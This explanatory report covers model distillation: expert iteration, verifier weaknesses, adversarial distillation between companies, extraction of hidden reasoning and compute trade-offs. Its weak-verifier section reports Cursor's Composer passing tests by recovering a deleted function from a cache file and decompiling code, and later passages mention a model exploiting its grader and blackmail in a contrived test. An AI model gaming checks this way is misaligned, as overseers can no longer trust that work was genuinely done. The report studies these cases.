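Anthony, Tian and Barber named this method expert iteration in 2017 and applied it to the board game Hex. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, from the same year, used it to learn Go without any human games. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability pₐ for each move a, along with an estimate v of who will win. A tree search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, and the number of times it explores each move gives a better set of probabilities, πₐ. After the game, which ends with result z,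 the network trains on

loss = (z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ ln pₐ + a regularization term

The first term uses the result of the game, which the rules determine exactly. The second is the cross-entropy from logit distillation, with the search as the teacher and the network as the student. After three days of playing itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Search remained important after training. In a later, larger version, the network alone had an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 with search.

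Paul Christiano proposed a similar cycle, called iterated distillation and amplification, for tasks that have no exact rules. In the amplification step, a person splits a difficult question into easier ones, has copies of an AI assistant answer them, and combines the answers. Distillation then trains the assistant to give the combined answer directly, and the person uses the new assistant for harder questions. The aim is to train AI on tasks that people can't judge unaided, while keeping their judgment in the process. Christiano described AlphaGo Zero as a proof of concept. In 2018, he and two colleagues tested the idea on simple algorithmic problems, with a program in place of the person. The method depends on people being able to split hard questions into easier ones, and on small errors not building up over many rounds.

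STaR (Zelikman and colleagues, 2022) applied the cycle to written reasoning. The model attempts each problem, and the developer keeps the reasoning that leads to correct answers. When the model gets a problem wrong, the developer shows it the right answer and asks for reasoning that leads to it, then removes the answer from the prompt before training. As with Cursor's hints, the model writes its training text using information it won't have later. A 6-billion-parameter model trained this way roughly matched a fine-tuned model 30 times its size on a test of common-sense questions.

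R1's training also followed a short version of the cycle, in which RL replaced the search and alternated with fine-tuning on selected solutions.

DeepSeek also tried to imitate AlphaGo Zero more closely and failed. It used a tree search to find answers, then trained both the language model and a separate model that estimated how promising each partial answer was. A Go player chooses among at most 361 points, but a language model chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens at every step. DeepSeek therefore had to limit how far the search could extend each branch, which often left it stuck with mediocre solutions. The model that judged partial answers was also hard to train, and the search could not improve without it. DeepSeek notes that its failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

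### Weak verifiers

The cycle can only be as good as its way of selecting answers. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct solution but also 5% of wrong ones. The share of accepted solutions that are correct is then p / (p + 0.05 × (1 − p)), which gives:

| Model's success rate | Share of accepted solutions that are correct |
|---|---|
| 30% | 90% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0% | 0% |

The same verifier is adequate for problems the model can often solve but nearly useless for the hardest ones, which the model would need to learn from to improve. A model trained repeatedly against such a verifier may also learn to produce the kinds of wrong solutions it accepts.

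Cursor saw this happen with software tests. To create training tasks, it removed features from existing programs and had Composer rebuild them, using the programs' tests to check the result. In one case, Composer found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct another developer's programming interface. The tests passed, but Composer had bypassed the exercise. Cursor discovered both cases with automated monitoring.

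DeepSeek graded answers mainly by exact rules and by comparison with a reference answer, which are both hard to exploit. It considered the comparison reliable for short, definite answers but not for long or open-ended writing, which has no single correct answer. Grading each reasoning step with a trained model worked less well, because steps were hard to define and judge, and the model being trained learned to exploit the grader. Search-and-distill cycles therefore have the best prospects in mathematics, programming and games.

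### Loss of variety and model collapse

Training on successful answers makes them more likely and all other answers less likely. If the model stops producing a rare approach that would solve a harder problem, later rounds can't select it. RL has the same difficulty. The method DeepSeek used compares each attempt's reward with the average for the same question, so a group of attempts that all fail has no effect on the model. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 92% chance of containing no success. Training then depends on easier problems, and the resulting changes can make the model even less likely to solve the hard one.

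Kim and colleagues report this effect in their 1.5B model. Of 18 test problems that the model had solved in one to four of 256 attempts, it failed three every time after RL. But chance alone could produce this result. A model with an unchanged success rate of 2 in 256 would fail all 256 new attempts at a problem about 13% of the time, which is two or three problems out of 18.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent loss of variety in RL-trained models when each was given up to ten attempts. Developers can also counteract such a loss by changing the training problems. As Composer began to solve most of its training tasks, Cursor selected and created harder ones. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for the previous version.

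Model collapse is a more general form of the problem. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models degrade when each generation trains only on text from the previous one. Suppose a correct but unusual expression appears in one sentence in 1,000. A random sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on that sample may never produce the expression, and its successors cannot recover it. Over many generations, rare material disappears first and the output becomes more uniform.

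But Gerstgrasser and colleagues found, also in 2024, that collapse doesn't occur if developers add each generation's output to the original human data instead of replacing it. The cycles described above also train on selected output. A verifier brings in information from outside the model, such as whether a program runs or who won a game. AlphaGo Zero trained only on its own games and kept improving. DeepSeek's short cycle also went back to V3-Base, a model trained largely on human text, for each round of fine-tuning. Model collapse is a serious objection to repeated plain imitation but a much weaker one to cycles with a reliable verifier.

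### Reinforcement learning on distilled students

A developer can also apply RL to a student after distillation, so that it no longer trains to imitate the teacher. Dang and Ngo (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*, did this with DeepSeek's 1.5B student for about $42. They used 7,000 mathematics problems, with six attempts at each, and trained on four chips within 24 hours. They report that the student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8% to 46.7%, above the 44.6% of OpenAI's o1-preview. The best checkpoint came after 50 steps. In two of their three experiments, accuracy fell after 150 to 200 steps, and the model began to mix languages.

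The result didn't hold up when Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the same model with ten random seeds. They tested DeepScaleR the same way, which other developers had made by applying RL to the same student. The table gives the average and the standard deviation between runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 1.5B student | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| After the $42 run | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
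| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The $42 run brought no significant gain on either exam, and the 46.7% was probably mostly luck on a 30-problem test. DeepScaleR was the only RL-trained version of the 1.5B student that improved reliably across the benchmarks. Dang and Ngo put its training cost at $3,629, about 86 times theirs. RL can therefore improve a small student beyond what distillation gave it, but $42 of training was not enough, and DeepScaleR still scores far below R1's 79.8%.

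### Which method makes new problems solvable

A model with better accuracy on a single attempt may be solving problems it could not solve before, or solving more reliably the ones it already solved occasionally. Yue and colleagues tried to tell which in 2025 by giving models many attempts at each problem. As Kim and colleagues describe the results, RL raised accuracy on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the original model solved as many problems as the RL-trained one. DeepSeek's 7B distilled student solved more problems than its starting model even with many attempts. On this evidence, distillation widened the set of problems the model could solve, while RL mostly made it more reliable on those it could already solve.

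The retests by Hochlehnert and colleagues fit this pattern, although they used the results to argue against a loss of variety. The table shows the change in percentage points from each model's starting point, with one attempt and with ten. The last is a 7B Qwen model trained on R1's traces.

| Model | Training | 2024, one attempt | 2024, ten attempts | 2025, one attempt | 2025, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
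| DeepScaleR | RL | +9.0 | +0.2 | +4.4 | +2.2 |
| II-Thought | RL | +2.5 | −3.6 | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| s1.1-7B | Distillation | +5.7 | +13.5 | +11.9 | +10.4 |

When the models had ten attempts, DeepScaleR's gain on the 2024 exam almost disappeared, while the distilled model's gain more than doubled. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the RL runs, unlike the distilled model, started from a model that had already learned from R1.

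Kim and colleagues investigated why distillation widens the set of problems a model can solve. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek's 1.5B student solved 70.0% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, while its starting model solved 56.7%. Giving the starting model another 256 attempts did not raise its score. They then trained their own student on solutions by QwQ-32B, using only problems that the starting model had solved at least once. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%, but with many attempts it did no better than the starting model. They conclude that distillation makes new problems solvable only if the teacher's solutions contain new knowledge, and that new ways of reasoning only improve reliability.

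The experiment doesn't establish that distinction. Its student learned from at most 30,000 solutions, while DeepSeek's learned from 800,000, and the experiment's selection process removed the hardest problems. More practice or harder problems could explain the difference just as well as new knowledge could. But the result suggests that distillation has to include problems the student can't yet solve if it is to extend the range of problems the student can solve.

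The claim about RL has also met several objections:

- Many attempts leave room for lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, and found that RL-trained models then kept their lead.
- Some tests are too easy to show a difference. In Kim and colleagues' main RL experiment, the untrained model already solved 97.2% of the test problems at least once in 256 attempts, which left RL almost no room to add more.
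- RL may need more time. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek's 1.5B student for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. It learned to solve some on which it had previously failed every time.
- RL can change the solutions themselves. Kim and colleagues' 1.5B model learned far more from the RL model's correct solutions than from its own, so RL had done more than repeat the original ones more often.

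Short RL runs therefore seem mainly to make a model more reliable, while longer runs can probably extend the range of problems it can solve. Distillation can give a student new abilities with less compute than RL, but the teacher usually had those abilities already.

The best available model has no stronger teacher to learn from. It can use selection, hints and repeated cycles, but these only work if it sometimes produces something worth learning. DeepSeek attributes part of RL's success on V3-Base to pretraining on large amounts of mathematics and code, which enabled the model to propose plausible solutions that RL could reinforce. A larger or better-pretrained model can occasionally succeed where a weaker one never does, and RL can then raise its success rate. This fits the view in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that going beyond the limits of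 human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

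## Distilling another company's model

The company with the best model has no stronger one to distill, but its competitors can pay to use its model and train their own on the answers. Distillation is legal and common, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally forbid customers to build competing models this way. In testimony to the US Senate, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) described breaking this rule as a contractual violation. The industry calls such a breach adversarial distillation, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) distinguishes from distillation authorized by the model's owner.

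### What an outsider gets

An outside developer normally receives only text, so it has to use trace distillation. An authorized partner may also get the teacher's probabilities, or even its hidden states.

The outsider can also use the teacher as a grader. The student writes several answers, the teacher picks the best, and that choice becomes a reward in RL. This gives less feedback than on-policy distillation, but it is useful for tasks that no exact verifier can check. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese developers Zhipu and Xiaomi used Claude models to judge answers.

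A developer that distills another company's model pays for the teacher's output but not for its training. DeepSeek's 800,000 distillation samples came to 4.3 billion tokens. At $20 per million output tokens, the price of Claude Opus 5.5, they would cost about $86,000, or a few times more if the developer discarded most of the answers. The developer still has to pretrain its own student, which costs far more.

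A company distilling another company's model usually doesn't get the full reasoning trace, because OpenAI and Anthropic show users only a summary. Take the earlier question about a shirt that costs $40 after a 20% discount. A model might first answer $48, calculate that 20% off $48 is $38.40 rather than $40, and start again. The summary might be "divided 40 by 0.8 to get 50". A student model trained on that summary gets the correct method, but not the mistake, the check or the correction.

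### How much the hidden reasoning adds

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an internal study of this question. It had three steps:

1. A teacher model worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks.
2. Two copies of the same pretrained student learned from its work. One saw what users normally see, which is the final answers, the use of tools and summaries of the reasoning. The other saw the exact reasoning traces.
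3. OpenAI compared the two students after fine-tuning and again after further RL, with different amounts of compute available for answering.

After fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces usually did better than the other student. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning, this student led only at the largest compute budget OpenAI tested and fell behind at smaller ones. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* mentions that the advantage persisted at higher budgets but not that it reversed at lower ones.

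OpenAI has only modest support for its conclusion that hiding the traces can limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. A developer that wants a competitive model will probably apply RL after distillation, so the second comparison is more relevant, and its result was mixed. The reversal may have occurred because a student that imitates full traces probably writes longer ones and needs a large budget to finish them.

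The study also measures only what the hidden traces add. Both students learned from the teacher's answers and tool use, so even if hiding the traces had a large effect, the study would not show how much ability students gain from the visible text.

### Skills without the safeguards

OpenAI's larger concern is that a student can learn dangerous skills without the original model's safeguards. In its example, a student trained on many harmless answers about finding software flaws may learn skills that also help an attacker. Anthropic reports, without giving figures, that in its own research, models distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the training text contained little about either subject.

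There are good reasons to expect a distilled model to lack its teacher's safeguards. Some safeguards, such as classifiers that screen requests and checks on who is using an account, are separate programs, so the teacher's text doesn't show how they work. The teacher's trained refusals appear in its text only when somebody asks for something forbidden. A developer collecting solutions to programming problems has little reason to make such requests, and can delete any refusals it gets.

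An experiment with a different kind of restriction supports this explanation. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to student models in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*. Across 76 pairs of questions, the teacher was 45 points more censored on topics sensitive in China than on matched topics. The students got better at finance but were no more censored than the American model they started from. The experiment covered one subject, and the company that ran it promotes its own distilled model.

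Other traits do transfer. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted behaviors in a version of Google's Gemini that had only been through supervised fine-tuning. They traced two of these behaviors, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the model that had written the training answers. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the answers with those of a different teacher removed the behavior, but deleting the prompts did not. In 2023, models trained on ChatGPT's answers also picked up some of its caution. A distilled model may therefore keep some of its teacher's traits, but nobody can yet predict which ones.

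A developer can also add its own safeguards to the student. The risk is greatest if it adds none, or if it publishes the student's parameters, because others can then remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

### What Anthropic alleges

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's September report gives much larger numbers. The last column shows the number of exchanges divided by the length of the period.

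| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million exchanges, and Alibaba accounts for 80% of it. Anthropic says Alibaba used reasoning it had extracted from Claude to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic also names MiniMax and SenseTime but gives no totals for them. It says SenseTime bought other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

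Not all of the 190 million exchanges became training samples. Anthropic says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude for engineering work. It also says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models'. A single long agent task may also take hundreds of exchanges. But even if only 1% of the exchanges became training samples, that would be more than twice as many as DeepSeek used to train its R1 students.

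These are Anthropic's claims about its competitors, and although it says it has high confidence in its attributions, outsiders can't inspect the account records behind them. OpenAI has made a more cautious claim about Moonshot, reported in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI said that over 4,000 users made 16,000 attempts to extract hidden reasoning on two days in July, and that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of the campaign. It did not know whether all the users belonged to one group, and it said the attempts did not necessarily succeed.

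Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model was a product of distillation. Anthropic published its accusations in September, so the denial doesn't address them in detail.

Independent researchers have found some circumstantial evidence against Moonshot. They gave several open models 90 questions along with the first few words of a closed model's hidden reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* For some prompts, Moonshot's Kimi K3 produced continuations strikingly similar to those of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines, showed no such similarity to Claude. The researchers wrote that their work "cannot causally establish distillation".

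### What Chinese documents show

Public documents provide firmer evidence of the practice, though not of its scale. In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* gives several examples:

- In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 samples in two languages.
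- In 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.
- In 2026, researchers at the same university and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate several agents.

The researchers published these methods themselves, so what they did is not in dispute. But the examples are far smaller than the campaigns Anthropic describes, and most use old teacher models. Reuters' review therefore confirms that Chinese developers train on American models' output, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's numbers. The university, Alibaba and Meituan did not respond to Reuters.

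Chinese policy documents encourage distillation as a way to get cheap models into factories, but they do not tell companies to distill American models. At a meeting in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to a US official. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organized collection of its outputs.

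American developers distill other companies' models as well. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Nathan Lambert writes that NVIDIA's recent Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open models, and that the Olmo models he works on were distilled from a mix of open and closed ones. Elon Musk's company xAI has distilled OpenAI's models. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk about this in court, he replied that AI companies generally distill. Distilling a closed model against its owner's terms raises more objections than distilling an open one, but Lambert regards it as a long-standing gray area.

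### How far behind the followers are

An Economist article carried by Hindustan Times in October 2026 puts Chinese models about three to six months behind the best American ones. In it, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. The article doesn't explain how Khan arrived at this estimate, and nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have achieved without American models to learn from.

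The argument for a large effect is that distillation reduces the computing power a developer needs. According to the same article, each of America's technology giants has more advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors combined. Distillation lets a developer with fewer chips skip much of the search that RL requires. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, therefore lists three ways China could make up for its shortage of compute: distillation, espionage and acquiring more chips. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed.

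Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, telling Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. For example, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, devised an architecture called Hyper-Connections, which it says made mixture-of-experts models converge 1.8 times faster. DeepSeek developed the idea further and used it in DeepSeek-V4. The Economist also points out that more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, but this is weaker evidence because it doesn't show where they work.

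Experiments on trace distillation also suggest that much of Chinese developers' progress is their own, since a model with weak pretraining still did poorly after learning from Ye and colleagues' samples. A Chinese developer has to do the pretraining itself, although the data may include text from American models. Distillation could plausibly be worth several months, as Khan estimates, without being the main source of Chinese models' abilities. Wildeford and Bearman consider the practice a serious threat in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, but even they acknowledge that it is unclear how much ability it transfers.

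### Whether a follower can overtake the leader

The Economist compares China to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never passes it. Part of this is simple arithmetic. Suppose the leader uses a new model internally for one month before releasing it, and the follower then needs three months to collect its answers and train on them. Even a perfect copy arrives four months late. If h is the value of the follower's own improvements, measured in months of the leader's progress, then

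lag = 1 + 3 − h

The follower overtakes the leader only if h is greater than 4. That threshold rises if the leader keeps its best model private for longer. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5, which is not available to the general public.

However, distillation does not itself keep h small. A follower can go beyond its teachers by selecting their best answers, combining several of them or applying its own RL. Its handicap is having less compute for those steps than the leader. The comparison with a water-skier also fails if the leader stops, because a Chinese developer, unlike a skier, can continue on its own, through pretraining and RL.

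A subtler objection is that distillation might keep a developer from learning how to improve its models. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July 2026 that the company would not rely on distillation, because it could help ByteDance keep closing the gap but would hardly let it pull ahead. IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”* (2026) reproduces a speech in which Zhu Wenjia, who works on the company's post-training, gave two further reasons. He expects distillation to become less useful as models do more of their thinking in a form that people can't read. He also argues that adding several trillion tokens of distilled text after pretraining improves a model so much that the team can no longer tell whether the pretraining was good.

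The second argument is convincing, but a developer could avoid much of the problem by testing each pretrained model before adding the distilled text. ByteDance's own results don't settle the question. Zhu Wenjia admits that the company is still clearly behind OpenAI and Anthropic, and Zhang acknowledged that refusing to distill was making it fall behind. No Chinese developer that distills has overtaken the American leaders, and neither has ByteDance. "Cannot overtake" is therefore too strong, and it is safer to say that distillation alone won't put a follower ahead.

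### Closing off access

OpenAI and Anthropic have made hidden reasoning harder to extract. In OpenAI's automated tests, attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. OpenAI was testing its own defenses, though, and attackers will look for methods that the tests didn't include. The company also acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

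Anthropic says its measures have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99%, but that the effect may not last. Distillers can switch to another model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu stopped trying to copy the cyber skills of Claude Fable and moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because it judged their safeguards weaker. Distillers can also buy other people's conversations with a model, a trade that Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers harder to stop than direct attacks.

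The defenses also have drawbacks. The Economist reports that Anthropic may give up 5 to 7% of its revenue, and that it now charges for requests even when Claude flags them as suspected distillation and refuses to answer. An honest customer who is wrongly flagged would pay without getting an answer. Some users have to prove their identity to keep their accounts. With GPT-6.2, software that edits an earlier message in a conversation loses the reasoning that came after it. When a company shows only summaries of a model's reasoning, users have less information for checking an answer, and outside researchers can't study the reasoning itself.

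Governments have mostly made threats so far. In July, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and trade blacklisting "will be on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounts to theft. China warned in September that it would take countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. In November, the United States also announced tighter limits on chip sales to China, which give Chinese developers another reason to distill.

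Broad restrictions could hurt American developers too. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argues that open-source AI depends on distillation and that limiting it would put the United States at a disadvantage. Rules against fraudulent accounts and stolen credentials would not affect most of that work, but a general rule against training on other companies' outputs would affect NVIDIA's Nemotron and the Olmo models.

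## How much compute distillation frees and where it goes

Distillation can also help the leading company by letting it move chips from serving users to research. How much this helps research depends on how many chips were serving users and on whether users ask for more once answers get cheaper.

### How companies divide their computing power

AI companies rarely publish how they split compute between research and development (R&D) and serving users. The best-known estimate is Epoch AI's for OpenAI in 2024, which relies on press reports about documents for investors. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for R&D and $1.8 billion on serving users, or 26% of the total. The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. They also presumably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

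Only about $500 million of the R&D compute spending went to final training runs, which produced released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Zhipu (Z.ai). The MiniMax figure is especially uncertain because one of its video models may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train.

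Less is known about OpenAI's later spending. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute for 2025 at about $9 billion. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on all its compute in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 budget. These figures would put R&D at a little over half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025, but they come from different dates and may not count the same things.

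The best recent data come from Anthropic's IPO prospectus. The shares below are calculated from the amounts in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which had to estimate the amounts for the last two rows.

| Anthropic's compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | 44% | 27% |
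| Free access, at most | 5% | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 52% | 66% |

Paying and free users together used about half of Anthropic's compute in early 2025 and a third a year later, although revenue grew 14-fold in between.

According to the Economist article carried by Hindustan Times, RL and related techniques use over half of American developers' computing power, up from 5% in early 2024. It's unclear from the article whether this figure covers all their compute or only training compute. If it covers all compute, RL would use at least three quarters of the research compute at a developer with a research share like Anthropic's. Much of RL consists of generating rollouts, which is the same kind of computation as answering users, so chips that stop serving users are well suited to it.

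### A model with a fixed stock of chips

Suppose a company uses half its chips to serve users and half for research. It distills its large model into a student that needs a fifth as much compute to run, then moves 60% of its traffic, measured by compute, to the student. That traffic used to occupy 30% of the company's chips and now occupies 6%, which frees 24%. If the freed chips all go to research, research's share rises from 50% to 74%, or 1.48 times what it was.

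More generally, if users take up a share s of the chips, a share m of their traffic moves, and the student costs c times as much as the teacher, then

research compute after / before = 1 + s × m × (1 − c) / (1 − s)

The cost ratio of a fifth matches the list prices in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), where the small model, Luna, costs a fifth as much per token as the flagship, Sol. But list prices only roughly follow costs, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed whether it distilled Luna. The 60% figure is just an assumption.

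The gain can be expressed as the time compute normally takes to grow by the same amount. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that each year the compute used to train a notable model has grown four- to fivefold and the world's total stock of AI chips 3.3-fold. At fivefold growth, a company gets 1.48 times as much compute in ln 1.48 / ln 5 = 0.24 years, or about three months. The table uses the same student with the splits reported for real companies.

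| Split before the switch | Serving users | Freed | Research compute | Months of growth at 5× a year | Months at 3.3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half and half | 50% | 24% | 1.48× | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | 49% | 23% | 1.46× | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | 34% | 16% | 1.24× | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 26% | 13% | 1.17× | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The half-and-half assumption fits Anthropic in early 2025 but is too generous for the other two cases.

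However, these companies have sold small models for years. If they distilled them, the reported splits between serving and research already include much of the saving. Suppose that 60% of Anthropic's traffic had moved to such students by the first half of 2026, cutting the compute needed to serve the same traffic to 52% of what it would otherwise be. Without students, serving would have used 65% of the chips instead of 34%, leaving 35% for research instead of 66%. Distillation would therefore have nearly doubled Anthropic's research compute. This is an upper limit, because customers would have bought less at the teacher's price.

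### Subtracting the cost of training

Distillation frees compute only after the student has saved more than its training used. Training a student with N parameters on D tokens takes 6ND operations. Serving one token takes 2N operations with the student and 10N with a teacher five times its size, so the student saves 8N per token. It therefore makes up for its training after serving 0.75D tokens, or 7.5 trillion if it was trained on 10 trillion. If the teacher also has to process all the training text to supply its probabilities, that adds 10ND operations and raises the threshold to 2D, or 20 trillion tokens. A popular model can reach either figure, but one that is replaced by a better model within months may not.

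The fixed-stock model can also include the compute used to train the teacher and students. If final training runs take a tenth of R&D compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, they use 5% of all chips. Epoch AI's ranges imply that GPT-4o mini took very roughly a seventh as much compute to train as GPT-4o, so it is reasonable to allow 1% of the chips for students and 4% for the teacher.

| Costs counted | Share of chips | Freed after costs | Research compute |
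|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 24% | 1.48× |
| Training the students | 1% | 23% | 1.46× |
| Also running the teacher on all their text | 2.7% | 21.3% | 1.43× |
| Also training the teacher | 6.7% | 17.3% | 1.35× |

The last row applies only if the company trained the teacher for no other purpose. In this example the teacher still serves 40% of the traffic, so the company would have trained it anyway.

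Distilling an already pretrained student takes much less compute than the second and third rows allow. Thinking Machines Lab reports that, compared with more trace distillation, its on-policy method cut operations by a factor of 9 and GPU-hours by a factor of about 18. The saving in GPU-hours was larger, it says, because the teacher can grade tokens in parallel.

### When cheaper answers attract more use

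The model so far assumes that users ask for the same number of answers after the switch. In practice, a lower price attracts more use, and this rebound takes back part of the saving. Its size depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If the company passes on the entire saving, the price drops to a fifth, and users buy 5^e times as many tokens. Each token takes a fifth of the compute, so the moved traffic needs

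5^e × 1/5 = 5^(e − 1)

times as much compute as before.

| Elasticity | Tokens used by the moved traffic | Its compute, relative to before | Chips freed | Research compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 20% | 24% | 1.48× |
| 0.5 | 2.2× | 45% | 17% | 1.33× |
| 1 | 5× | 100% | 0% | 1× |
| 1.42 | 9.8× | 197% | −29% | 0.42× |

With an elasticity above 1, the cheaper student would increase the number of chips needed for users. At 1.42, research would lose more than half its compute. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports the 1.42 figure and presents it as confirmation of the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently can raise total consumption. But the figure comes from a simulated market, where the modelers' setup determines the response to a price cut, so it is not evidence about real customers.

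Data on real use suggest a lower elasticity overall. *State of AI* (2026) analyzed 100 trillion tokens of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Demand was inelastic on the whole, and customers used expensive models heavily when those models were better or more trusted. Some very cheap, fast models were an exception, because people used them for so many more tasks that total consumption rose. Distillation mainly produces cheap, fast models, so the traffic that moves to student models may well be more elastic than average.

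*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that prices have fallen sharply while total use has grown, and considers this consistent with a Jevons-like rebound. It suggests that some kinds of agent work aren't worth doing until tokens fall below a certain price. But models also got much better as their prices fell, which would have raised use even if prices hadn't changed. To measure how much use responds to price, a company would have to change the price of the same model for some customers and not for others.

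Fixed budgets would also produce a large rebound. Many companies have begun to limit what their engineers spend on AI after heavy use earlier in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). A customer who always spends the full budget has an elasticity of 1, since they buy five times as many tokens when the price is five times lower. A customer who needs only a fixed number of answers has an elasticity near 0. The evidence doesn't support a single number, but 0.5 to 1 seems a reasonable range for the traffic a student would serve. If the company sold users everything they asked for, it would then free 17% of its chips at an elasticity of 0.5 and none at 1.

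### Rationing when chips are scarce

A company short of chips doesn't have to meet all of its users' demand. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. A company in that position can limit each customer's use or keep part of the saving as profit. For example, if it halves the student's price instead of cutting it to a fifth, use doubles at an elasticity of 1, and 18% of the chips are still freed. At an elasticity of 1.42, 14% are freed.

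It is harder to tell whether companies do this. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) describes demand as growing faster than capacity and gives the main objective of the company's serving work as "to serve more tokens with the same hardware". This suggests that OpenAI uses at least part of the saving to serve more users. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 lowered the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 while preserving the company's margins, so it also passes savings on to customers.

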